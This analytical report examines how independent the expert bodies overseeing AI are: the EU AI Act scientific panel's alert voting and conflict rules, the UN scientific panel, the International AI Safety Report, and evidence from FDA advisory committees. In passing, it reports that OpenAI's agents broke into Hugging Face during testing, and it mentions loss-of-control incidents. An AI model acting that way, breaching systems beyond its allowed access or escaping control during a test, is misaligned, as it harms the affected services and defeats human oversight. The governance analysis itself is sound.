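The Commission publishes the members' declarations and biographies in one file. According to the Commission's summary, most members work in academia and the others in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Neither these categories nor an employer's name shows who funds a member's work, because a university laboratory may depend on a company's grants and an independent research group may test models for a fee. For example, according to CAIS's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026), Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, but his job there is not evidence of a tie to a developer.

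The form could be more informative. Members must name a funder and give the dates and a description, but there is no column for the amount, so a travel grant and a whole laboratory's budget could look alike. The question about research funding also covers the member's institution, so a member at a large university might have to answer yes because of money that went to colleagues she has never met.

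The declarations are also hard to find. The Commission takes technical steps to keep them out of search results, so searching for a member's name together with a company's would probably miss the form. It promises to keep each form online only while the member serves. A researcher who wanted to know years later whether members with industry funding had voted differently would need saved copies of the forms. They would also need a record of the votes, which the regulation does not require anyone to publish.

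The Commission does not have to publish the restrictions it places on panel members. An outsider may know that a member once worked for a developer but not whether she has to withdraw when the panel discusses that company.

### How an alert reaches the AI Office

The panel can issue a qualified alert on the legal ground that a model poses a concrete risk, such as letting untrained people attack hospital networks across Europe, or that it meets the AI Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, which meet those conditions, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate other models, based on criteria such as their number of registered users. Designation brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks, report serious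 incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The panel can therefore use an alert to draw attention to a model that should be under these stricter rules but isn't.

The Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for a task, after consulting the chair, but it pays them only if the AI Office requested the task. A member who starts an alert herself can claim at most her expenses. This might deter her from pursuing a modest suspicion that would take weeks to check, particularly if the AI Office is offering her paid work at the same time, though it probably won't deter anyone who expects a catastrophe.

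When the draft is ready, it needs 31 votes on a full panel, however many members take part.

| Members taking part | Share who must vote yes |
|---|---|
| 60 | 52% |
| 50 | 62% |
| 45 | 69% |
| 40 | 78% |
| 35 | 89% |
| 31 | 100% |

With 30 members taking part, the panel cannot issue an alert even if they all agree.

Under this voting threshold, being strict about conflicts of interest makes an alert harder to pass. If the developer of the hospital-hacking model had funded the laboratories of 15 members, and the Commission told them to withdraw, the other 45 would still need 31 votes. Each withdrawal would have the same effect as a no vote, even if the member would have voted yes. If the threshold counted only the members free to vote, 23 of the 45 would be enough. The panel can't make that change itself, because its rules of procedure can add detail to the majority requirement but can't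 go below it. Dismissing a member, unlike telling one to withdraw, does lower the threshold, so 30 votes are enough when one seat is empty.

If the vote succeeds, the panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure channel that the AI Office provides. The office's two-week period starts only once the alert is complete, and the regulation does not limit how often the office can ask for more information before then.

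The AI Office then uses its powers or closes the alert. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq. A developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Before it acts, the office must inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. If the office acts, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures.

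No article of the regulation obliges the AI Office to give the panel a reason for closing an alert. It must, however, explain two less important refusals, when it decides that a request for a developer's documents is unnecessary or disproportionate and when it turns down a national authority that wants the panel's help.

### Getting documents from a developer

The panel can base an alert on published research, members' own tests or hearings with outsiders. Getting a developer's internal documents takes a separate request, which only a rapporteur can make. When members start an alert themselves, the Commission decides whether to appoint a rapporteur. It can therefore limit such an inquiry to public evidence before anyone has asked the developer for anything.

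To request documents from a developer, the rapporteur needs the backing of 20 members and must show that she can't do her task without the documents and is asking for no more than she needs. The AI Office has two weeks to weigh the request against the developer's trade secrets. Even if it finds the request justified, the regulation permits but does not require it to prepare a demand to the developer. The AI Office can also withhold the developer's answers from her if it foresees a risk to data security. But it must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests and its decisions, so the member states could notice if it habitually refused.

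It makes sense for this threshold to be lower than the one for an alert, because 20 members who suspect a problem can ask for evidence that might persuade the 11 more needed for an alert. However, most of the panel would not be allowed to read that evidence.

The panel may not need internal documents to send an alert, since a "reason to suspect" is enough. The documents would matter more when the AI Office decides whether to close the alert. A developer could easily dismiss an alert based on public evidence by replying that the panel hadn't seen its safety tests.

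### What members owe the Commission

A developer has limited influence over a member who follows these rules, but the Commission has much more. It selects all 60 members, assigns the paid work and decides after two years who stays. Under Article 5 of the regulation, it also appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, despite a 2025 LexisNexis report that the chair would no longer need the Commission's endorsement.

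The AI Office has some direct influence over the panel because it provides the secretariat, together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat manages members' conflicts of interest, organises hearings and proposes the panel's rules of procedure. It also has to agree to those rules, so members can't change how they vote on alerts to the AI Office without the secretariat's consent.

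The regulation lets the Commission dismiss a member who loses her independence or breaches confidentiality, and the call also lets it dismiss one who can no longer contribute effectively. Supporting an alert isn't a ground for dismissal under the regulation, but the Commission itself judges whether the grounds apply, and neither text sets up an appeal. The Commission can also let a member's two-year term run out without any grounds. A member who believes the AI Office wrongly closed an alert can't use confidential information to make her case in public, and she could lose her seat if she did.

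Panel members can also depend on the Commission for funding outside their panel work. ICCL argued that impartial experts would be easy to find because the Commission and the member states fund the best academics. That funding may keep academics from depending on industry, but it gives them another reason to stay on good terms with the Commission.

Alessandro Abate, the panel member who also has a post with the AI Office, is its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The regulation bans members from having ties to AI providers but not to the Commission, and it covers their other work for the Commission only when that work is evaluating a model. In principle, Abate could therefore vote on an alert and then advise the AI Office on how to respond to it, unless officials have told him not to do both.

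The AI Office has reasons to prefer fewer alerts. It had about 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and it must decide on each complete alert within two weeks. Most leading developers are American, and President Trump firmly opposes regulating the sector. An alert about a risk the office had overlooked would also embarrass it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, has called on the Commission to guarantee the office political backing and operational independence, which suggests he isn't sure it has them.

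An office in this position might also welcome an alert, because the support of at least 31 outside experts would help it defend a decision to restrict a powerful company's model. There is no public sign that the Commission has put pressure on any member.

### Could an alert stay secret?

The panel could send an alert, and the AI Office could close it, without the public hearing of either. The publication rule in the regulation covers the panel's opinions and recommendations on its legal tasks. The more natural reading is that the AI Office may publish an alert but doesn't have to, because the call lists qualified alerts separately from opinions and recommendations and leaves them off the list of documents to publish. A lawyer could still argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, since alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's legal tasks. Neither the regulation nor the call requires the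 AI Office to announce that it has closed an alert.

The public might also learn of an alert in other ways. According to the call, the Commission should hold back documents only for the reasons in the EU's freedom of information law. A journalist could use the same law to ask for any alert the AI Office had received, although the Commission could refuse to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation. If the panel held a hearing while preparing an alert, the Commission would have to publish the hearing's participants and conclusions.

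Some alerts should probably stay confidential for a while, because a description of how a model breaks into hospital networks could help attackers, and a company could lose customers over a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. Keeping the number of alerts secret is much harder to justify. The AI Office could publish how many it receives and closes each year without naming a model, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

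### Independent members or an independent group

Zenner accepts some industry ties as long as the panel is impartial as a group, mainly because he wants competent members. He thinks earlier European expert groups had mixed results and too many AI generalists, who were often involved in public debate but had little to do with the technology. He also wanted members in their twenties and thirties who influence how advanced AI develops. He gives much of the credit for the adoption of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to the hands-on vice-chairs who helped write it.

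The voting threshold partly supports his view. If 12 members had ties to a developer and all voted no, an alert could still pass if 31 of the other 48 (65 per cent) voted for it. A dozen biased members would make an alert harder to pass, but they couldn't block one alone or push one through against a rival company.

ICCL wants the Commission to eliminate conflicts altogether, and its best argument is legal. It cites *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, a March 2024 judgment, as a case in which a company successfully challenged a decision for a lack of objective impartiality. ICCL takes this as a reason to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. If the courts applied such a standard to the panel, a developer might succeed in challenging a fine because one expert had a grant from its competitor, even if the other 59 had none. The risk is smaller for the alert itself, because the developer would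 be challenging what the AI Office did afterwards, which may be based on the office's own evaluation.

A panel of 60 can absorb a few biased votes, so Zenner's standard is reasonable for voting. It works badly for the rapporteur and contributors, who may be the only members to read a developer's documents, and for those who advise on the measures after an alert. ICCL's standard seems right for these roles, and it would hardly limit the panel, because the Commission would need to find only three qualified members without a tie to the developer. The regulation requires the Commission to consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, but doesn't require it to choose people who have none.

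### Has the panel issued an alert?

The panel has discussed subjects that could lead to an alert, such as the loss-of-control incidents on the agenda of its special meeting on 9 October 2026. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert, but this is weak evidence that the panel sent none, since the Commission does not have to disclose alerts.

There are ordinary reasons why the panel might not have sent an alert. The AI Office can question developers without one, and it issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. With those inquiries under way, an alert might have added little except a deadline. Some of the October agenda also fits the alert procedure badly, because an alert has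 to concern a general-purpose model and recursive self-improvement is partly a worry about how a whole industry does its research.

Officials also disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development, The New Indian Express reported. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the EU can enforce the act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects its internal market. If he is right, the AI Office could act on an alert from the panel about a model that escaped during a test. Otherwise, the office might have to close the alert because it had no power to act.

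## How independent are the international scientific panels on AI?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not report to a regulator, so its members have no equivalent of the EU's AI Office to please. The UN General Assembly appoints them and, unlike members of the EU's panel, they may work for AI developers while they serve. The British government first commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio has chaired that report and also co-chairs the UN panel.

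### How the UN panel got its members

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the UN panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee. The EU's panel does not limit how many members may share an affiliation.

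An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. According to the *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Secretary-General António Guterres then sent the General Assembly 40 names for 40 seats. Governments could accept or reject his list, but it included no spare candidates.

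The UN General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

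Governments had already argued about their own influence over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance and have the UN provide only administrative help, and they were unwilling to put ODET in charge of it.

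ODET helped review applicants to the panel and coordinates its secretariat, but the FAQ says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. The three people who helped draft and edit the panel's first report answered to the panel on content and to the UN's university on administrative matters.

### Can the panel warn anyone?

The resolution calls for one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and for thematic briefs whenever the panel considers them necessary. It does not mention warnings. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and the panel is supposed to analyse existing research rather than conduct investigations.

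The UN nevertheless calls the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI an "early-warning system" in its FAQ. The panel can fill that role through its briefs because it can choose their subjects and publish them without anyone's permission. It released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in as an advance unedited version, less than three months after its first report. The panel effectively issued a warning when it named OpenAI in the announcement and wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

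The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had similarly recommended that working groups release reports on timely subjects as preliminary drafts once the group had approved them. Faster release means less checking, and Oweke notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

A brief from the UN panel also has less effect than an EU qualified alert, because the AI Office has to decide what to do about an alert, but nobody has to respond to a brief. The resolution doesn't give the UN panel a right to see developers' documents. Unlike with the EU panel, outsiders can't work out how many of the UN panel's 40 members could block a brief, because the resolution sets no voting threshold.

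### Members with company jobs

Eleven of the 40 short expert biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page mention a past or present role in a technology company or a similar business.

| Tie | Members |
|---|---|
| Current post at a large US technology company | Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) |
| Current post at another large company | Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models) |
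| Founder, partner or chief executive of a smaller business | Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions) |
| Past role | Jian Wang (founder of Alibaba Cloud) |

The UN itself documented these ties. But its biographies of the members are only a few lines long and don't cover shareholdings, consultancy or research grants, so the other 29 members may have ties too.

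When Guterres presented the list, he told reporters that members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a UN transcript. For a member employed by Google DeepMind, that can only mean that she doesn't take orders from the company in her panel work. Each member has made a promise to that effect, but it doesn't affect the DeepMind employee's salary or any shares she might own.

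The UN panel's brief on OpenAI is a test of the panel's independence, because Barral and Nickel work for two of OpenAI's competitors and Abebe Tadesse works for Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. When the US Cyber Safety Review Board examined Microsoft, the board's deputy chair withdrew because she worked for Google. The UN panel did not say in its announcement whether any of these three members withdrew, and the resolution contains no rule on recusal.

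Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. He considers this a good example of combining concentrated expertise with credible safeguards. However, some of these arrangements may be private, and the example would be better if readers could see which recusals applied to the brief.

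On the day the brief came out, Barral told reporters in New York that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. She was answering a question about a former Anthropic employee who had said developers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Her answer is poor evidence of her employer's influence, because Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel and has no job with a developer, made much the same point at the same event, and Bengio warned against "shouting very loudly".

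Companies also have another place at the UN. Common Dreams reported that a new AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include technology executives, was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs it with Rwanda's president. Salesforce can put its case to governments through Benioff, so it is harder to argue that the scientific panel needs a seat for the company's chief scientist, Savarese. The better argument for including him is that he is also a Stanford professor who knows the technology well, which would be true even if he didn't work at Salesforce.

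### Checking the criticism from Umeå

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report gave readers no way to judge the panel's independence. They also said they had found no evidence of capture.

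The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) acknowledges "financial and in-kind contributions" from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but doesn't give amounts or conditions. Readers therefore can't tell whether a government lent the panel a meeting room or paid for most of its work. The founding resolution asks for voluntary contributions to be made public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names does little to provide that.

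Members of the UN panel must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and for as long as they serve, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures, and the members page contains no declarations.

Tucker and colleagues slightly misquote the report when they criticise how it handles disagreement. They quote it as noting that "no member endorses every point", but the report says that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", so some may. Their main objection still holds, because the panel's job includes documenting scientific disagreement and this disclaimer does not identify the points on which members differed. The report does present conflicting findings. In one US dataset, for instance, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. But that is a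 difference between two countries, and it doesn't show what the members disagreed about.

Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the report's claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. The main chart of test scores uses data collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation rather than a developer. However, the chart shows the "best published score" on each test, and developers may have published some of those scores. The report also cites companies' own accounts of their models, including those of Meta and Sberbank, which both employ panel members. These citations seem harmless, since they appear among a dozen similar ones.

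The panel could hardly avoid using evidence from developers. According to its report, developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. But the panel could mark which figures came from a developer and explain how it allowed for that. Tucker and colleagues ask for such an explanation, which would take the panel very little effort.

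They also thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's work. The UN had partly answered this before they wrote, in an FAQ that ruled out UN review of the findings. The report also states that the panel had "full discretion" over its content. Governments can comment, because the resolution lets the co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. One such briefing, the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), took place on 19 June, 12 days before the report came out. At that point a government could press the co-chairs about a passage that worried it, but it had no vote on the text.

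The panel's choice of topics is harder to check. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report prioritises the most advanced models and catastrophic risks, which some of the panel's best-known members study, over the harms of existing systems. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, sees the UN's influence instead. He argues that the report's support for spreading AI quickly through poorer countries continues a line the UN has taken for years, and risks making those countries more dependent on the companies whose power the report criticises. Both critiques could be partly right, since the report has chapters on health, jobs, human rights and child safety as well as on security. A published account of how the panel chose its topics would help to show how far the scientists' interests and the UN's shaped the report.

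The Umeå researchers followed their own advice by disclosing that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that their laboratory receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation.

### Ties through funders

On 25 September, four days after the panel announced its brief on OpenAI, the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation into the panel's links to donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, and the headline names OpenAI and Anthropic.

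A tie of this kind is less direct than Barral's job at Google DeepMind, because it passes through a third party. Suppose a wealthy donor invested in Anthropic and also funds a panel member's research institute. Even if the investment and the grant were both on public record, the records would not show that the donor cares what the panel writes, that the member knows about the investment, or that it affected anything the panel wrote. The direction of any bias would also be hard to predict, because an investor in Anthropic might want the panel to play down the dangers of AI in general but could gain from a harsh brief about OpenAI.

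The UN's acknowledgement of "conflicts" in the headline is not necessarily an admission that anyone acted improperly, because the resolution assumed that candidates would have conflicts and required them to disclose these. Neither a correction to the article nor a new conflict rule for the panel appears to have followed. The UN could have avoided much of the trouble by publishing the members' declarations, because readers would then have learned about the ties from the members instead of from a newspaper.

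### The International AI Safety Report

The other international assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, depends much more on one government and one person. Britain announced it at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's notice on the report. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

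An international panel of experts advises the chair of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The report lists these advisers by country, and several of them worked for the governments that it is meant to inform. France's adviser was its national coordinator for AI, and Israel's was the head of its national plan for AI infrastructure. Japan's adviser on the interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came from a company, Sony Group.

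Advisers can object to a draft, but Bengio had authority over the report's scope and the selection of its writers and senior advisers, as Kahl describes. The UN panel, by contrast, needs broad agreement among 40 people, some of whom work for developers. Giving a single chair this authority makes it harder for an official or a company employee to weaken a sentence, but it also makes the report more vulnerable to the chair's blind spots.

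Britain pays for the report. In April 2025 it gave notice of a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The first reason in the notice, which Kahl quotes, was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". The report needed researchers and writers who answered to the chair, and Mila could employ them. This probably made the text more independent of British officials, since civil servants did not have to write it, but it also meant that the chair's own institute received the money.

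British law requires the government to assess conflicts of interest before awarding such a contract. A member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary. According to Kahl, the minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that the assessment took place.

Before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for keeping a separate report on the risks of advanced AI, led mainly by independent scientists, because a UN process would be slower and less technical. The UN's brief on the Hugging Face break-in suggests that its panel can work quickly. A second report is still useful as a check on the first, but less so if the same people work on both. Bengio has led both, Balaraman Ravindran advised the safety report on India's behalf and sits on the UN panel, and Mila says members of its community contributed to the UN's preliminary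 report. If the two assessments agree about a danger, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent assessments would be.

### One scientist, several seats

Bengio sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, chairs a group that advises Canada's AI safety institute, and has held federal advisory roles in Canada since 2019. Kahl, who compiled this list, says his questions are for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio.

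The clearest example in Bengio's case is the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. He joined its expert advisory board in July 2025. The fund later awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to a project he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally, and is at most about 2.6 per cent of the £27 million the fund had by February 2026. The government announced the project and named him as LawZero's founder.

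In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what part the advisory board plays in grants, what interests its members had declared, and how recusals worked. The government answered that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions", which deals with the most serious worry, but it did not answer the questions about declarations and recusals. Kahl points out that an adviser who can't choose the winners might still influence a programme's priorities, and so what kinds of project can win. The first call for applications came out on the day the government announced the board, so it matters whether officials had consulted the members beforehand, but the public record doesn't show whether they had.

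The fund also has industry partners, so some company money may have reached an organisation led by the UN panel's co-chair. This indirect tie is weak evidence against the panel's independence, because any company money came through a government programme with other funders, and the panel's brief was critical of OpenAI.

There is a good case for appointing someone like Bengio to several bodies. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and few people of his standing can advise governments on advanced AI. Someone who works with several institutions can also tell one what another has tried, as long as the information isn't confidential. Each body had its own reasons for choosing him. Limiting each expert to one post would deprive most of these bodies of his knowledge, and his places might go to people with closer ties to developers.

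The problems come mostly from the combination of an expert's roles. Each institution checks the conflicts that matter to its own decision, so a contracts office looks at the contract and a grants office looks at the grant. Kahl thinks each body should consider an expert's other roles where they affect the work it is giving them, and shouldn't assume that another body has done so. He doesn't want a global supervisor of appointments.

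Shared errors are a separate problem. If Bengio were wrong about how likely people are to lose control of AI, the same mistake could appear in advice to the UK, the EU, Canada and the UN. Panel members also have limited time. The UN panel held a three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones in the three months before its first report. A co-chair with several other posts probably has to leave more of the drafting to colleagues and staff, whose interests the public knows even less about.

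### How governments edit the climate panel's summaries

Governments can shape a scientific report without writing any of it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which many people took as a model for the AI panel, publishes long reports by scientists, each with a short summary for policymakers. Governments help decide what questions a report covers, comment on drafts, and approve the summary line by line.

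Suppose the authors have written that a country can't meet its target without closing its coal plants. A delegate from a coal exporter asks them to replace "coal plants" with "high-emission sources". The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence, but this one only makes the sentence vaguer, and hundreds of other lines are waiting for approval, so they accept it. The summary is still accurate and the full chapter still mentions coal, but a minister who reads only the summary won't see coal mentioned there.

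Governments find it harder to dismiss a text they approved themselves, just as central banks find it harder to dismiss an ESRB recommendation they helped to draft. Oweke argues that a scientific body cut off from governments can become irrelevant to them, and the American objection to the UN panel suggests this could easily happen. But the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and approval has become more difficult as climate policy has become more politicised. A report on AI that took even two years would describe outdated models.

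The UN's AI panel has no such approval step. This protects its text, but it also means the panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's plenary, where all member governments decide the rules of procedure, including the policy on conflicts of interest. Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that doesn't set out how the panel should make its rules.

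The IPCC has also faced concerns about conflicts of interest, despite having a written policy. In September 2026 the Guardian and other media reported 20 cases that raised strong concerns among the 223 lead authors of the working group that assesses how to cut emissions. Eleven of the cases were linked to Saudi Arabia, according to the National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. Two authors worked for Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. The IPCC listed one of them under Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post. In March its conflict of interest committee had reported no conflicts among the authors selected for the next assessment.

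The French broadcaster RFI reported another case, involving someone more senior, in Bosmann-Delzon's *En el IPCC, el regalo envenenado del petróleo malasio para una copresidenta*. Joy Jacqueline Pereira, who co-chairs the same working group, accepted an environmental prize in 2024 from a trust that Shell, Petronas and Exxon Mobil had created. A prize is a weaker tie than a salary, and it doesn't show that her judgement changed. But IPCC authors declare their interests in confidence, so outsiders had to rely on journalists to learn about these ties.

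Governments can't edit what the UN's AI panel writes, but the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review in 2027, about halfway through the current members' three-year terms. Members who want the panel to survive that review, whether they work for Google DeepMind or a university, have a reason not to offend the governments that will decide.

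## How much do members' interests change a board's decision?

Outsiders rarely see how the members of an AI board vote, so nobody has measured how much their interests affect the result. The best measurements come from drug regulation in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for non-binding advice on questions such as whether to approve a new drug. The committees meet in public, and the transcripts record who voted for the drug and often whether a member had declared receiving money from its maker or a competitor.

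The FDA mostly follows its advisory committees' votes. Joseph Daval's research group compared the votes with the agency's decisions from 2010 to 2021 and found that they agreed about 86 per cent of the time, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. But the agency approved about a third of the drugs that its committees had voted against. When they disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

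### Votes at 76 meetings

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006), the first large study, covered all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter declared a financial interest at 73 per cent of them, most often consulting fees or shares. Members were recused in only 1 per cent of their appearances. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA to get fuller disclosure.

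To compare votes, Lurie and colleagues narrowed their sample to the 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug. The vote was unanimous at 34 of these, and at many others no member had declared a tie to any affected company. That left 23 meetings where they could compare members with ties to members without. For each meeting, they divided the share of members with ties who voted for the drug by the share of members without ties who did, and then combined the results.

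The combined ratio was 1.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17), so if 50 out of 100 members without ties backed a drug, about 55 out of 100 members with ties would. For members with ties to a competitor, the ratio was 1.20. For members with ties to the drug's own maker (the sponsor), it was 0.74, but this came from only 11 meetings and the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39. The data are therefore consistent with a strong bias against the sponsor, a fairly strong bias in its favour, or no bias.

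Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, and it stayed the same at four. The majority did not change at any meeting. The 10 per cent figure comes from a ratio that describes how individuals vote, but their discussion treats it as the increase, for each member with a tie, in the chance that the whole meeting favours the drug. The recount suggests that these individual differences seldom decide a meeting.

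A well-known counterexample is a 2005 committee meeting on the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the members who had conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside the study's dates, and Lurie and colleagues would have excluded it anyway because the FDA classed it as a general meeting rather than one about a specific product.

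### Ties to one company or to several

Members with money from a competitor were more likely to support the drug, though they might be expected to want it to fail. The FDA concluded that members tend to vote against their own financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any drug company may go with a friendlier attitude to the industry. They also thought the FDA might already have screened out the members closest to the sponsor.

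The FDA then paid a consulting firm to repeat the analysis. In *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) used Lurie's data and largely reproduced his results. They also added later meetings and committees on medical devices and biological products, for a total of 172 meetings. They found no evidence that a financial interest increases votes in favour of that interest. The FDA had already publicly disputed Lurie's interpretation, so it had a stake in the result, as Public Citizen had in Lurie's.

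A much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), partly resolved the disagreement. Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

Her results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of a yes vote for members with a given tie by the odds for members with no ties. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The last two columns convert her ratios into percentages for a drug that splits the other members evenly and for one that most of them support.

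| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Chance of a yes if it is 50% for other members | Chance of a yes if it is 80% for other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% | 82% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% | 86% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% | 95% |

The type of tie a member has to the sponsor matters far more than whether the member has one. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, later said at a conference covered by AJMC that a tie to the sponsor raised support by about 10 percentage points overall. Support rose from 50 to 85 per cent when the member advised the sponsor or owned part of it.

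These are correlations, and a company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already believe in its drug. In that case, serving on the board influences their opinion less than the correlation suggests. The cause matters less to whoever appoints a committee, because a committee full of the sponsor's advisers would lean towards the sponsor either way.

A later review by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, collected 18 studies and found mixed evidence on how conflicts of interest relate to members' votes. Panels that write treatment guidelines for doctors offer a rough comparison. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review that found a ratio of 1.26 for the association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations, but the interval of 0.93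 to 1.69 is consistent with no effect.

### When experts with ties leave

In the recount, Lurie assumed that the other members would have voted the same way if those with conflicts had been absent. A 2007 law provided a more realistic test by limiting how many members with conflicts the FDA could allow to take part.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with conflicts of interest were slightly more likely to vote for approval when conflicts were defined by the FDA's narrow measure, but less likely to when they were defined more broadly. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than either measure. Cooper and Golec also found that after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. The experts who were lost may have been harder to convince,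 but other things may also have changed after the law, such as companies submitting stronger applications.

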